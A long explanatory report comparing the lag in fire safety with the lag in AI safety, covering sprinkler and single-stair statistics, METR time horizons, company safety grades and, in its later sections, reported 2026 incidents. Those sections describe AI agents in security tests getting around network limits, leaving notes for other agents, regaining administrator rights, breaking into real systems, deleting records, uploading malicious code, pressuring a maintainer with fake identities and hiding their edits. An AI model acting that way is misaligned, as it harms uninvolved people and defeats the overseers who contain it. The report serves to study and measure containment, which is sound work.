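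The death rate per 1,000 reported fires is 89 percent lower in homes with sprinklers than in homes with no automatic extinguishing system (NFPA Journal (2024)). The injury rate is only 31 percent lower, partly because many people get hurt in fires too small to open a sprinkler, or while trying to fight the fire. The group with sprinklers includes homes where they didn't work, such as those with closed valves, so the benefit of a working system may be greater than 89 percent.

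Other differences between the two groups bias the figure in the opposite direction. In Messerschmidt's comparison, there were 12 deaths per 1,000 fires in homes with neither alarms nor sprinklers, 5.9 in homes with any kind of smoke alarm but no sprinklers, and 1.1 in homes with sprinklers and hardwired alarms. Some of the drop from 5.9 to 1.1 must come from better alarms. Modern apartment buildings also have self-closing doors, fire-rated walls and stairs that do not burn, and national death rates do not show how much each feature contributes.

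In high-rise apartment buildings, walls and doors seem to contain most fires even without sprinklers. According to the NFPA, fires stayed in one room 94 percent of the time without sprinklers and 98 percent of the time with them. Sprinklers still cut the share that spread beyond the room by two-thirds, from 6 percent to 2 percent.

Old and new towers also have different residents. Hopkins (2026), in *Predicting the Next Fatal High-Rise Fire in Maryland*, notes that thousands of people depend on high-rises for affordable housing, and that many of these towers are decades older than the sprinkler rules. People with little money are more likely to die in fires in any kind of building, so part of the difference in deaths between old and new towers is probably due to who lives in them. This weakens the simplest argument for sprinklers, even though Hopkins works for a trade group, the National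 Fire Sprinkler Association. The cleanest evidence is still the fire at One Meridian Plaza, where the same fire reached floors with and without sprinklers.

### The dispute over single-stair apartment buildings

If new apartments are much safer than old ones, a fire rule that makes them harder to build could cause deaths. Americans are now arguing over one such rule, which requires two staircases in apartment buildings of four to six stories nearly everywhere in the United States. Pew Charitable Trusts names only three major cities that allow a single staircase at that height: New York, Seattle and Honolulu. In testimony to Maine's legislature, Pew estimated that removing the second staircase saves 6 to 13 percent of construction costs and about 7 percent of the building's space. On a narrow lot, requiring a second staircase can make the project impossible.

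These buildings are low enough for most ladder trucks. The dispute is about whether sprinklers and fire doors, with a ladder as a last resort, can replace the second way out.

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Small Single-Stairway Apartment Buildings Have Strong Safety Record* (2025), written with the nonprofit Center for Building in North America, is the main evidence for changing the rule. The researchers counted fire deaths from 2012 to 2024. In New York, modern single-stair buildings of four to six stories had the same death rate as other homes. In New York and Seattle, they found no deaths in these buildings to which the lack of a second exit contributed. The finding depends on the buildings having sprinklers, smoke detectors, self-closing doors, protected stairs and walls that meet the code, according to FireRescue1, a news site for the fire service.

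A record of no deaths is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. By the statistical rule of three, if something has not happened in N years of exposure, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ N, with 95 percent confidence. If 100,000 people had lived in these buildings for all 12 years, the record would cover 1.2 million resident-years, and the true rate of deaths caused by the missing exit could be as high as 2.5 per million residents a year. That is twice the total fire death rate in modern apartments, so a record of this size would rule out a large danger but not a moderate one.

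Even a moderate danger might be worth accepting. Pew argues that the two-stair rule may raise the risk of fire deaths by discouraging new apartments. Pew's own death rates make it possible to test this. People who stay in an older apartment because nobody built the new one face 6.5 more deaths per million a year (7.7 minus 1.2). Call the share of would-be residents whom the rule keeps in older apartments *f*, and the extra deaths per million that a single staircase would cause *x*. The rule costs more lives than it saves if

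6.5 × *f* > *x*

If a single staircase doubled the death rate in modern apartments, *x* would be 1.2, and the rule would do net harm once it kept more than about 18 percent of those people in older buildings. This assumes that the buildings account for the whole difference in death rates between old and new apartments. If the residents account for half of it, the break-even share rises to about 37 percent. Nobody has measured how many people the rule keeps out of new apartments, so the calculation shows only that the rule could plausibly do more harm than good.

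### What firefighters object to

Fire chiefs, fire marshals and firefighters' unions have mostly opposed such changes wherever legislators have proposed them, according to CalMatters (2026). They worry about what happens after the first protections fail. In a single-stair building, a fire crew's hose may hold open the door between the fire and the only way out.

In NIST's tests of fires in strong wind, a broken window could let wind push hot gas and smoke from an apartment into the corridor and stairwell. Closing doors inside the building interrupted the flow. Self-closing doors are therefore more important in a single-stair building, where one faulty door could let smoke and hot gas into the only stairwell.

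On May 4, 2026, a fire in a Manhattan apartment building killed three people and injured 14. Smoke filled the only staircase. IAFF's *Deadly Manhattan fire exposes dangers of single-stair apartment design* (2026) presents the deaths as an example of why buildings need a second staircase, and accuses supporters of single-stair designs of "putting profits over safety". The fire is good evidence that a single staircase can leave residents trapped. How much it counts against Pew's proposal depends on whether the building was modern and had working sprinklers, because Pew does not claim that older single-stair buildings without sprinklers are safe.

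Supporters of single-staircase buildings often point to Europe. Alex Lee, a California assemblymember, told colleagues in 2023 that many European countries allow single staircases and have better fire safety records than the United States. California's legislature ordered a study, which was overdue when CalMatters wrote about it in February 2026. The comparison with Europe omits a condition in Germany, which accepts a single ordinary staircase only where the fire service's ladder can serve as the second way out.

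### Maryland's study of December 2026

Maryland's legislature asked for this kind of local information in a 2025 law. The law told the Maryland Department of Labor to study single-stair buildings of up to six stories and to consider, among other things, the water supply and the "presence and response capability of a professional fire department". The department published its *Building Code Requirements for Single–Staircase Buildings Study* (2026) on December 1.

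The department concluded that single-stair designs can make some housing projects more feasible, especially on constrained lots. It recommended that the legislature clarify the department's power to adopt standards for single-stair buildings of up to six stories, and authorize it to write statewide regulations in consultation with the state fire marshal. Maryland's towns and counties can already allow four stories with one exit if they follow the state fire code. Some officials and other parties read that code as allowing six with an alternative design, and one purpose of a state rule would be to settle whether it does.

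The department says it evaluated best practices for emergency response, and it discussed fire equipment and capacity with a code consulting firm in September 2026. It also spoke with the fire marshal's office and with the engineers who wrote a draft of the *Minnesota Single-Exit Stairway Apartment Building Study* (2025). It tried repeatedly to meet the Maryland State Firefighters Association and received a reply, but no representative attended. The recommendation in its summary sets no minimum for the local fire service, so whether a town without a ladder truck could approve a six-story building with one staircase would depend on regulations that nobody has written yet.

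A statewide standard suits some protections better than others. Sprinklers and self-closing doors work the same way in Baltimore as in a small town, but the time a ladder takes to arrive differs. The regulations could follow the German model and allow the sixth story only where the fire service can bring a ladder to the windows.

Maryland is one of more than three dozen states, cities and provinces that have studied or changed such rules since 2023, some for buildings up to the 75-foot high-rise threshold. The state's old towers probably pose a larger fire risk. A group convened under the Maryland State Fire Marshal held 16 public meetings about high-rise apartment buildings from before 1974 that have no sprinklers, and in 2025 it recommended a layered set of improvements. By Pew's national averages, moving people from an old apartment to one in a new single-staircase building would reduce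 their risk far more than adding a second staircase to the new building would.

### Disasters that a few years of averages leave out

Fires that kill more than one person make up less than a tenth of a percent of home fires in the United States but cause 26 percent of the deaths, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *Multiple-Fatality Fires in Residential Buildings (2021-2023)* (2024). About 200 occur each year, causing 720 deaths. In 91 percent of them, the building had no automatic extinguishing system. But sprinklers are also absent in about 90 percent of all reported structure fires, so the 91 percent figure alone is weak evidence about whether sprinklers prevent disasters.

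The largest disasters can distort a year's figures. In 2022, 18 catastrophic fires in the United States killed 113 people, including 17 in the Bronx tower at Twin Parks (NFPA Journal (2024)). The Twin Parks death toll was more than half the average annual toll for all U.S. high-rise apartment buildings.

A fire as deadly as the one at Wang Fuk Court, which killed 168 people, may not appear in the averages. If the United States had one such fire every 50 years, a five-year sample would have about a 90 percent chance of missing it. Spread over 50 years, the deaths would add 3.4 a year to the present 29, an increase of about 12 percent. Ordinary fires would still cause most of the deaths, so the averages are a reasonable guide to where the next dollar saves the most lives, but a poor one to the worst that can happen in one building.

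Protections can also fail together. Suppose sprinklers fail in one fire in 14 and a stair door fails to close in one in ten. If the failures are unrelated, both happen in one fire in 140. But if the same careless owner has closed the sprinkler valves and neglected the doors, both may happen in nearly every fire in that building. At Grenfell and Wang Fuk Court, a single renovation undermined protections for hundreds of homes at once. National averages mix such poorly protected buildings with thousands of well-kept ones, and death statistics can identify them only after a fire. An inspector can identify them sooner, since most sprinkler failures happen because somebody has shut the system off.

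## Measurements of AI capability and of AI safety practice

Fire researchers can compare a tower's height with a ladder's reach in feet, and a sprinkler's response time with a fire crew's in minutes. Measurements of AI capability and safety practice have no such shared unit. Evaluators express what models can do in hours of human work, and what companies do about safety in grades and percentages, so nobody can subtract one from the other to find how far safety practice lags behind capability.

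### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because scores on AI tests are a poor guide to how useful a model is in practice. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a time horizon of about four minutes.

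*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains how METR arrived at such figures using 228 software tasks. Software engineers typically made about four timed attempts at each task in total, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had too few usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempted the tasks repeatedly, and a program scored the results.

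METR next fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the curve is

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For a model with α = 2 and β = 1, the left side is zero at *p* = 0.5, so log₂(*t*) is 2 and the horizon is four minutes. At *p* = 0.8 the left side is about 1.4, so the horizon is a minute and a half. The tasks a model can complete reliably are therefore much shorter than its headline 50% horizon.

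The hours in METR's horizon are the time a person would need for a task, and the calculation ignores how long the model takes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents, warns against the common mistake of reading the horizon as the time an agent can work unattended. Leaving out the model's speed matters for containment because a fast agent leaves less time to stop it.

### An hour in March 2025, up to 27 hours in November 2026

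Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Those two points alone imply a doubling every 4.2 months, so the estimated pace depends on which models and tasks are included.

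A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows roughly tenfold in a year and 32-fold in 18 months. The British government took 18 months to ban combustible cladding after the Grenfell fire, and few of the legal changes after tower fires came sooner. At that rate of growth, if lawmakers wrote an AI rule today for models with a 27-hour horizon and it took effect 18 months later, it would apply to models with a horizon of 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

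This assumes that the trend continues, but its pace has varied so far. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025. At that pace, the horizon would grow sixfold in 18 months.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anything from 12 to 62 hours, though a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of growth at the current pace. The analyst could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the doubling time might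 be wrong as well.

METR has had trouble keeping its tasks hard enough for newer models. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), a METR researcher warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models mastered the existing tasks. Correcting one statistical mistake had cut the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, and those of older models by less.

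The November update also included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did poorly on some of them. They designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers, but such training is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

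Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that ordinary work is more like the judgment tasks. Naam compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released on their internal use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data implied for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark estimates are partly Naam's own construction, since they convert scores from a different index into hours instead of using METR's direct measurements. Even a 33-fold gap is only about 18 months of growth at METR's pace. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, which would mean that capability in real work is growing more slowly than METR's trend.

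### New York's tallest building from 1890 to 1913

The New York World Building, finished in 1890, was 309 feet tall to the top of its dome. The Park Row Building reached 391 feet in 1899, the Singer Building 612 in 1908, the Metropolitan Life Tower 700 in 1909 and the Woolworth Building 792 in 1913. The record height grew 2.6-fold in 23 years, or about 4 percent a year. Some lists include the World Building's flagpole and put the building's height at about 350 feet, which makes the growth slightly slower.

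| | Doubling time | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| New York's tallest building, 1890–1913 | About 17 years | 6 percent |
| AI time horizon, 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 6-fold |
| AI time horizon, latest estimate | 3.6 months | 32-fold |

Taken at face value, AI's doubling time is nearly 60 times shorter than that of tall buildings. If a fire code had taken a year and a half to write in the 1890s, towers would hardly have grown taller in the meantime. New York's officials had time to catch up, yet the lofts still had no sprinklers when the Triangle fire broke out. That is one reason not to blame the lag in tall-building safety mainly on the speed of construction.

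### Why an hour of task is not like a foot of height

Each foot of a tower's height adds the same 0.433 psi to the pressure a pump must supply, but equal increases in an AI's time horizon do not represent equal gains in capability. A horizon 32 times as long therefore does not mean 32 times the capability. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks were for AI, they found that difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

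Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has an even scale, on which each unit marks the same amount of improvement, like degrees on a thermometer. A higher score usually means a better model, but it doesn't show how much better. If so, there is no firm answer to whether AI progress is speeding up, because the answer can change with the scale. Nguyen and Fithian are less pessimistic. They found that, outside the flat stretch, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes humans.

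The larger problem in measuring lag for AI is that capability and containment have no common unit. For tall buildings, height describes both the building and the fire ladder. New York's ladders reached about 90 feet in 1911. If they reached as high in 1890, the part of the city's tallest building beyond their reach grew from about 220 feet that year to about 700 feet in 1913. Nobody can do this subtraction for AI, because the length of a task in hours can measure what a system is able to do, but not a responder's ability to contain its failures.

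The length of a task also does not measure its danger. An agent can delete a company's database in one short step, while a month-long proof in pure mathematics may endanger nobody. Lawmakers have mostly based the thresholds that trigger AI rules on the number of operations used in training. Developers can count these operations, but critics dispute how well they track risk.

### Letter grades for nine companies

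The broadest comparison of AI companies' safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. FLI gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas, and FLI averaged their grades.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
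|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The "existential safety" grades concern preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, including the controls companies place on models they use internally. Every company did badly here. (FLI's text puts the ceiling at C-, but no printed grade is above D+.)

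Of the eight companies graded both times, four received a lower grade, one a higher grade and three the same grade. This is limited evidence of a decline in safety practice, because grades could have fallen for other reasons. FLI had added two indicators, on safety incidents and on military use, and either could have lowered a company's grade even if its conduct had not changed. One expert had joined the panel. xAI had stopped answering the survey, and the index gives credit for answering it. The experts also set their own weights and may expect more of companies as models grow more powerful, so a lower grade could reflect growing danger from the models rather than less care by the company.

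The leading companies have improved since 2024. That year, FLI gave Anthropic a C and the other five companies D+ or lower, including an F for Meta, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since moved up to C. But at about the same time, reviewers found that the four highest-ranked companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

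FLI acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and sometimes cannot tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just doesn't disclose them. It could not assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this information.

### What safety frameworks promise

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for which capabilities require which safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

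The researchers acknowledge that a low score may be normal for a young field. Their most useful figure is therefore the score a company would get by copying its rivals' best practice on every criterion, which is 54 percent, three times the median. At least one developer has already committed to each of these practices, so the lag there is in adoption. Companies could not gain the other 46 points by copying each other. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and plans for a loss of control mostly described research still to be done.

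The scores cover companies' written commitments, not their conduct, which could be much better or worse than what they promise. The researchers also use "containment measures" to mean the security that keeps a model from being stolen or copying itself elsewhere. In a tall building, that would be closer to preventing a fire than to containing one with sprinklers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by contrast, is an expert review of published research and does not score companies. However, it cites SaferAI's work, and FLI used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own section on frameworks, so the three assessments are not fully independent.

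An update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in 2025. It also cites a study that used public disclosures to score 16 companies on how well they kept eight voluntary promises made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 probably do protect their weights but haven't disclosed how, since companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private.

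### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Events at Anthropic in the fall of 2026 show how hard it is for outsiders to check whether a company follows its framework. The framework adds duties once AI dramatically speeds up AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that this threshold is met when capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its stock offering documents, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

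METR had been investigating the same question with access to the company's internal evidence. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). AI had probably caused much of the gain, but METR had no decisive evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, took the findings to show that Anthropic had already crossed the line.

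Few readers can judge whether "imminently" or "already" is correct. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That may be true, and the company did let METR publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But anyone with a tape measure can check whether a building is over 75 feet, whereas the AI company that would bear the extra duties controls how much of the evidence the public can see.

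### How many people work on safety

Estimates of safety staffing are rough. In the Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) suggests that the people at AI companies who focus on safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred at most. Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, went organization by organization and counted about 1,100 full-time workers across the field in 2025, including those outside the companies and those who work on policy, up from about 400 in 2022.

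By those figures, the field doubles in size about every two years, far more slowly than the time horizon does. But the later count may include people the earlier one missed, and both depend on who qualifies as a member of the field. Neither is likely to include an engineer who builds access controls for agents, though that engineer may do more for containment than a researcher with "safety" in the job title. Headcount also doesn't measure what those people achieve. Averill and colleagues timed fire crews at work and could therefore measure how much a fourth or fifth firefighter helped, but nobody has published a comparable test of teams that respond to AI failures.

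### Evidence that safeguards have improved

The strongest evidence of progress comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In December 2025 it reported on its experts' attempts to get around the safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The experts needed about ten minutes to find a method that worked on every kind of forbidden request with the older model, and more than seven hours with the newer one. The time needed rose 40-fold in half a year, while METR's trend would have raised the time horizon only about threefold over the same period.

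The comparison covers only two models and one kind of misuse, and the experts still got past the safeguards. It also concerns prevention, since the safeguards are meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help at all. But it is a counterexample to the idea that protection must improve more slowly than capability. Protection can improve very fast when a developer has a clear target and testers keep attacking the safeguards.

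FLI's reviewers also credited Google DeepMind with extending its framework to misalignment and to models used inside the company, Anthropic with committing to outside audits, and Z.ai with building some meaningful capacity to respond to incidents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes more safety benchmarks, company policies and government institutes, but concludes that they are not keeping pace with deployment.

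### A growing lag, a stable one, or no measure

AI capability on checkable tasks is clearly growing very fast. Written frameworks have spread, and at least one safeguard has improved faster than the time horizon. The leading companies' grades are higher than in 2024 but have slipped or stalled since late 2025. None of these figures gives the date when a working means of containment first existed or the share of systems that have it, so we cannot tell from them whether the lag in containing AI failures is growing or stable.

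Only about three of FLI's 37 indicators directly concern containment: internal monitoring and control, the response to major incidents, and the reporting of serious incidents. The experts graded these mostly from documents. The evidence therefore suggests that nobody measures containment at companies or in governments in units that allow a comparison. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) have, however, rated 24 countries' readiness in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*.

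The growth rates do support the narrower conclusion that a safeguard will fall behind if people must redesign it for each new level of capability and the redesign takes 18 months. A safeguard that works regardless of capability need not fall behind. For example, canceling an agent's passwords stops a model with a 27-hour time horizon as surely as one with a one-hour horizon, unless the stronger model has found a way around the cancellation. Growing capability harms containment most by making such workarounds more likely, and time horizons do not measure that risk.

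Companies could measure containment much as the firefighters did in Virginia. Without warning the staff, an operator would release a harmless test agent that copies dummy records, then time how long the staff take to detect it, stop it and revoke its access. If they took 30 minutes and the agent worked ten times as fast as a skilled person, it would do five hours' worth of that person's work before they contained it. If the next model were twice as fast, they would have to contain it in 15 minutes to keep the damage the same. Results from many companies over several years would show whether the lag was growing.

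## Reports of AI agents breaking into outside systems

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shut down a misbehaving test agent within about an hour of the first alert. That summer, OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a Medicare website. These unplanned incidents give real figures for how long people need to notice such an agent, stop it and warn those affected.

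Most of the agents were taking security tests. To learn how dangerous a model could be if a hacker used it, a tester gives it a target to break into and switches off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. In a common format called capture the flag, the model must retrieve hidden data from another machine. The target should be fictional, and the tester is responsible for keeping the agent away from real systems.

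### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents had been looking for ways around their network limits since May. On May 8 an agent that was filling in a spreadsheet could not open some online files it needed, so it tried to break into an internal server that supplied agents with software. Within days, other agents were leaving each other notes on that server. On May 26 an OpenAI team saw an agent using the notes and reaching the internet without permission.

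OpenAI's August technical report describes two later chances to stop the agents. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a security test. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 heavy use by the agents crashed the server. Responders found that agents had gained administrator rights, so they took the server offline and canceled the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed its security tests on July 7, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

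Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected to find the answers to their test there. They downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It discovered its agents' role on July 20, after a new alert, and told Hugging Face the same day.

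OpenAI therefore acted one day after the July 19 alert, but 23 days had passed since the June 27 alert. Its tools had detected the activity both times. In June the responders misjudged the activity, and OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' notes.

Stopping the agents also took more than a day. OpenAI reported that by July 23 it had shut down all work with the model family mainly responsible, but it then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. On July 19, agents in a separate test had regained administrator rights using keys that earlier agents had left behind.

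Agents from OpenAI had also begun editing a public wiki on May 24. A moderator noticed in June and started deleting their pages, and the agents put up backups, according to SiliconANGLE. Visitors from OpenAI's network first browsed the site on June 21, and the editing stopped the next day. OpenAI explained that it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question", meaning that it reported unintended behavior in research publications, which are of little use to a moderator dealing with the edits as they happen.

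### The Medicare breach

Early on June 19, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It had first tried and failed to get data from another agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, which runs the website, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

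OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days of the 83-day delay. Those days are the hardest to excuse, because the company already knew enough to warn the agency. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long.

The delay inside the government was shorter, but it could matter more in an emergency, because a company reporting an attack in progress might have used the same inbox, which staff checked once a day. New York's fire telegraph was a similar weak point in 1911.

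Richard Marles, acting prime minister while Albanese was abroad, called the impact "relatively minor". He said the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). However, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the incident may have affected three other government systems. Albanese said at a press conference in New York that a forensic investigation was trying to establish which ones (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

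### Four cases at Anthropic

Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left them with access.

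Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests that day, identified the three cases by the next day and began notifying the organizations on July 27. The two organizations it could reach had not noticed anything. The earliest case dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months, although finding it took a day. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so somebody watching could have stopped it long before the end.

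Anthropic considered the harm caused by Claude Opus 4.7 the most serious of the three. The model's fictional target had the same name as a real company, and in four runs the model attacked the real company, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code. PyPI's security system removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the third case, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real.

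Anthropic found a fourth case in August, when it was assembling material for METR and realized that its first search had missed some transcripts. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

Anthropic's explanation changed as it learned more. In July the company called the cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. By late summer it conceded that its models were not "perfectly aligned", as TechSpot reports. Anthropic withdrew its original interpretation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements that they were in a simulation.

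Anthropic now attributes the cases partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. When the company showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output one piece at a time, without the task history, they were much more likely to recognize a real system. The internal model usually kept attacking when its case was replayed, so its original restraint may have been luck. This undercuts Anthropic's suggestion in July that more advanced models might respond better.

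### The UK institute's test in July

UK AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet to see what they could do with an attacker's usual resources. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, according to its *Incident Report*. Agents running Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

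In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic found no such attempt at concealment in its own four cases.

The unauthorized activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, general security monitoring alerted the institute's security team to unusual data leaving a test machine. The team ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but the agents had been active for up to three days before the alert. AISI says that monitoring built to watch the test as it ran could have caught the behavior sooner.

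The institute notified GitHub, which hosts the software project, and published its account on August 4. It has since tightened its network controls. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### Replaying the attack with the evidence changed

AI investigators can come close to rerunning an incident with one condition changed, which a fire inquiry cannot do with a burned building. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces the institute's replays, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

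The researchers took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who had no part in the test. Then they let the model continue, with simulated tools and no internet connection. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm a real person.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and outside the task. But with all 16 in place, it still continued to attack, or to prepare an attack, in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 (12 percent), so a direct prohibition worked much better than evidence of harm. With so few runs, the true rate with the prohibition could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

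Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios to see whether the problem went beyond one incident. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
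| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 look far safer. They were also much more likely to raise the possibility that their alignment was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 percent of its runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behavior rather than from recognizing the test.

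GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent may overstate what it would do to a real target, because in 89 percent of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than it looks, because the model mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for stopping. Opus 5.5 made no attempts in 300 runs, but by the rule of three that is still compatible with a true rate of up to 1 percent in such scenarios.

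### Who noticed, who stopped it and who was told

| Case | Detection | Containment | Notification | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, public wiki, from May 24 | A moderator, in June | The moderator deleted pages; editing stopped on June 22 | Public notice on September 5 | OpenAI stopped treating such cases mainly as research |
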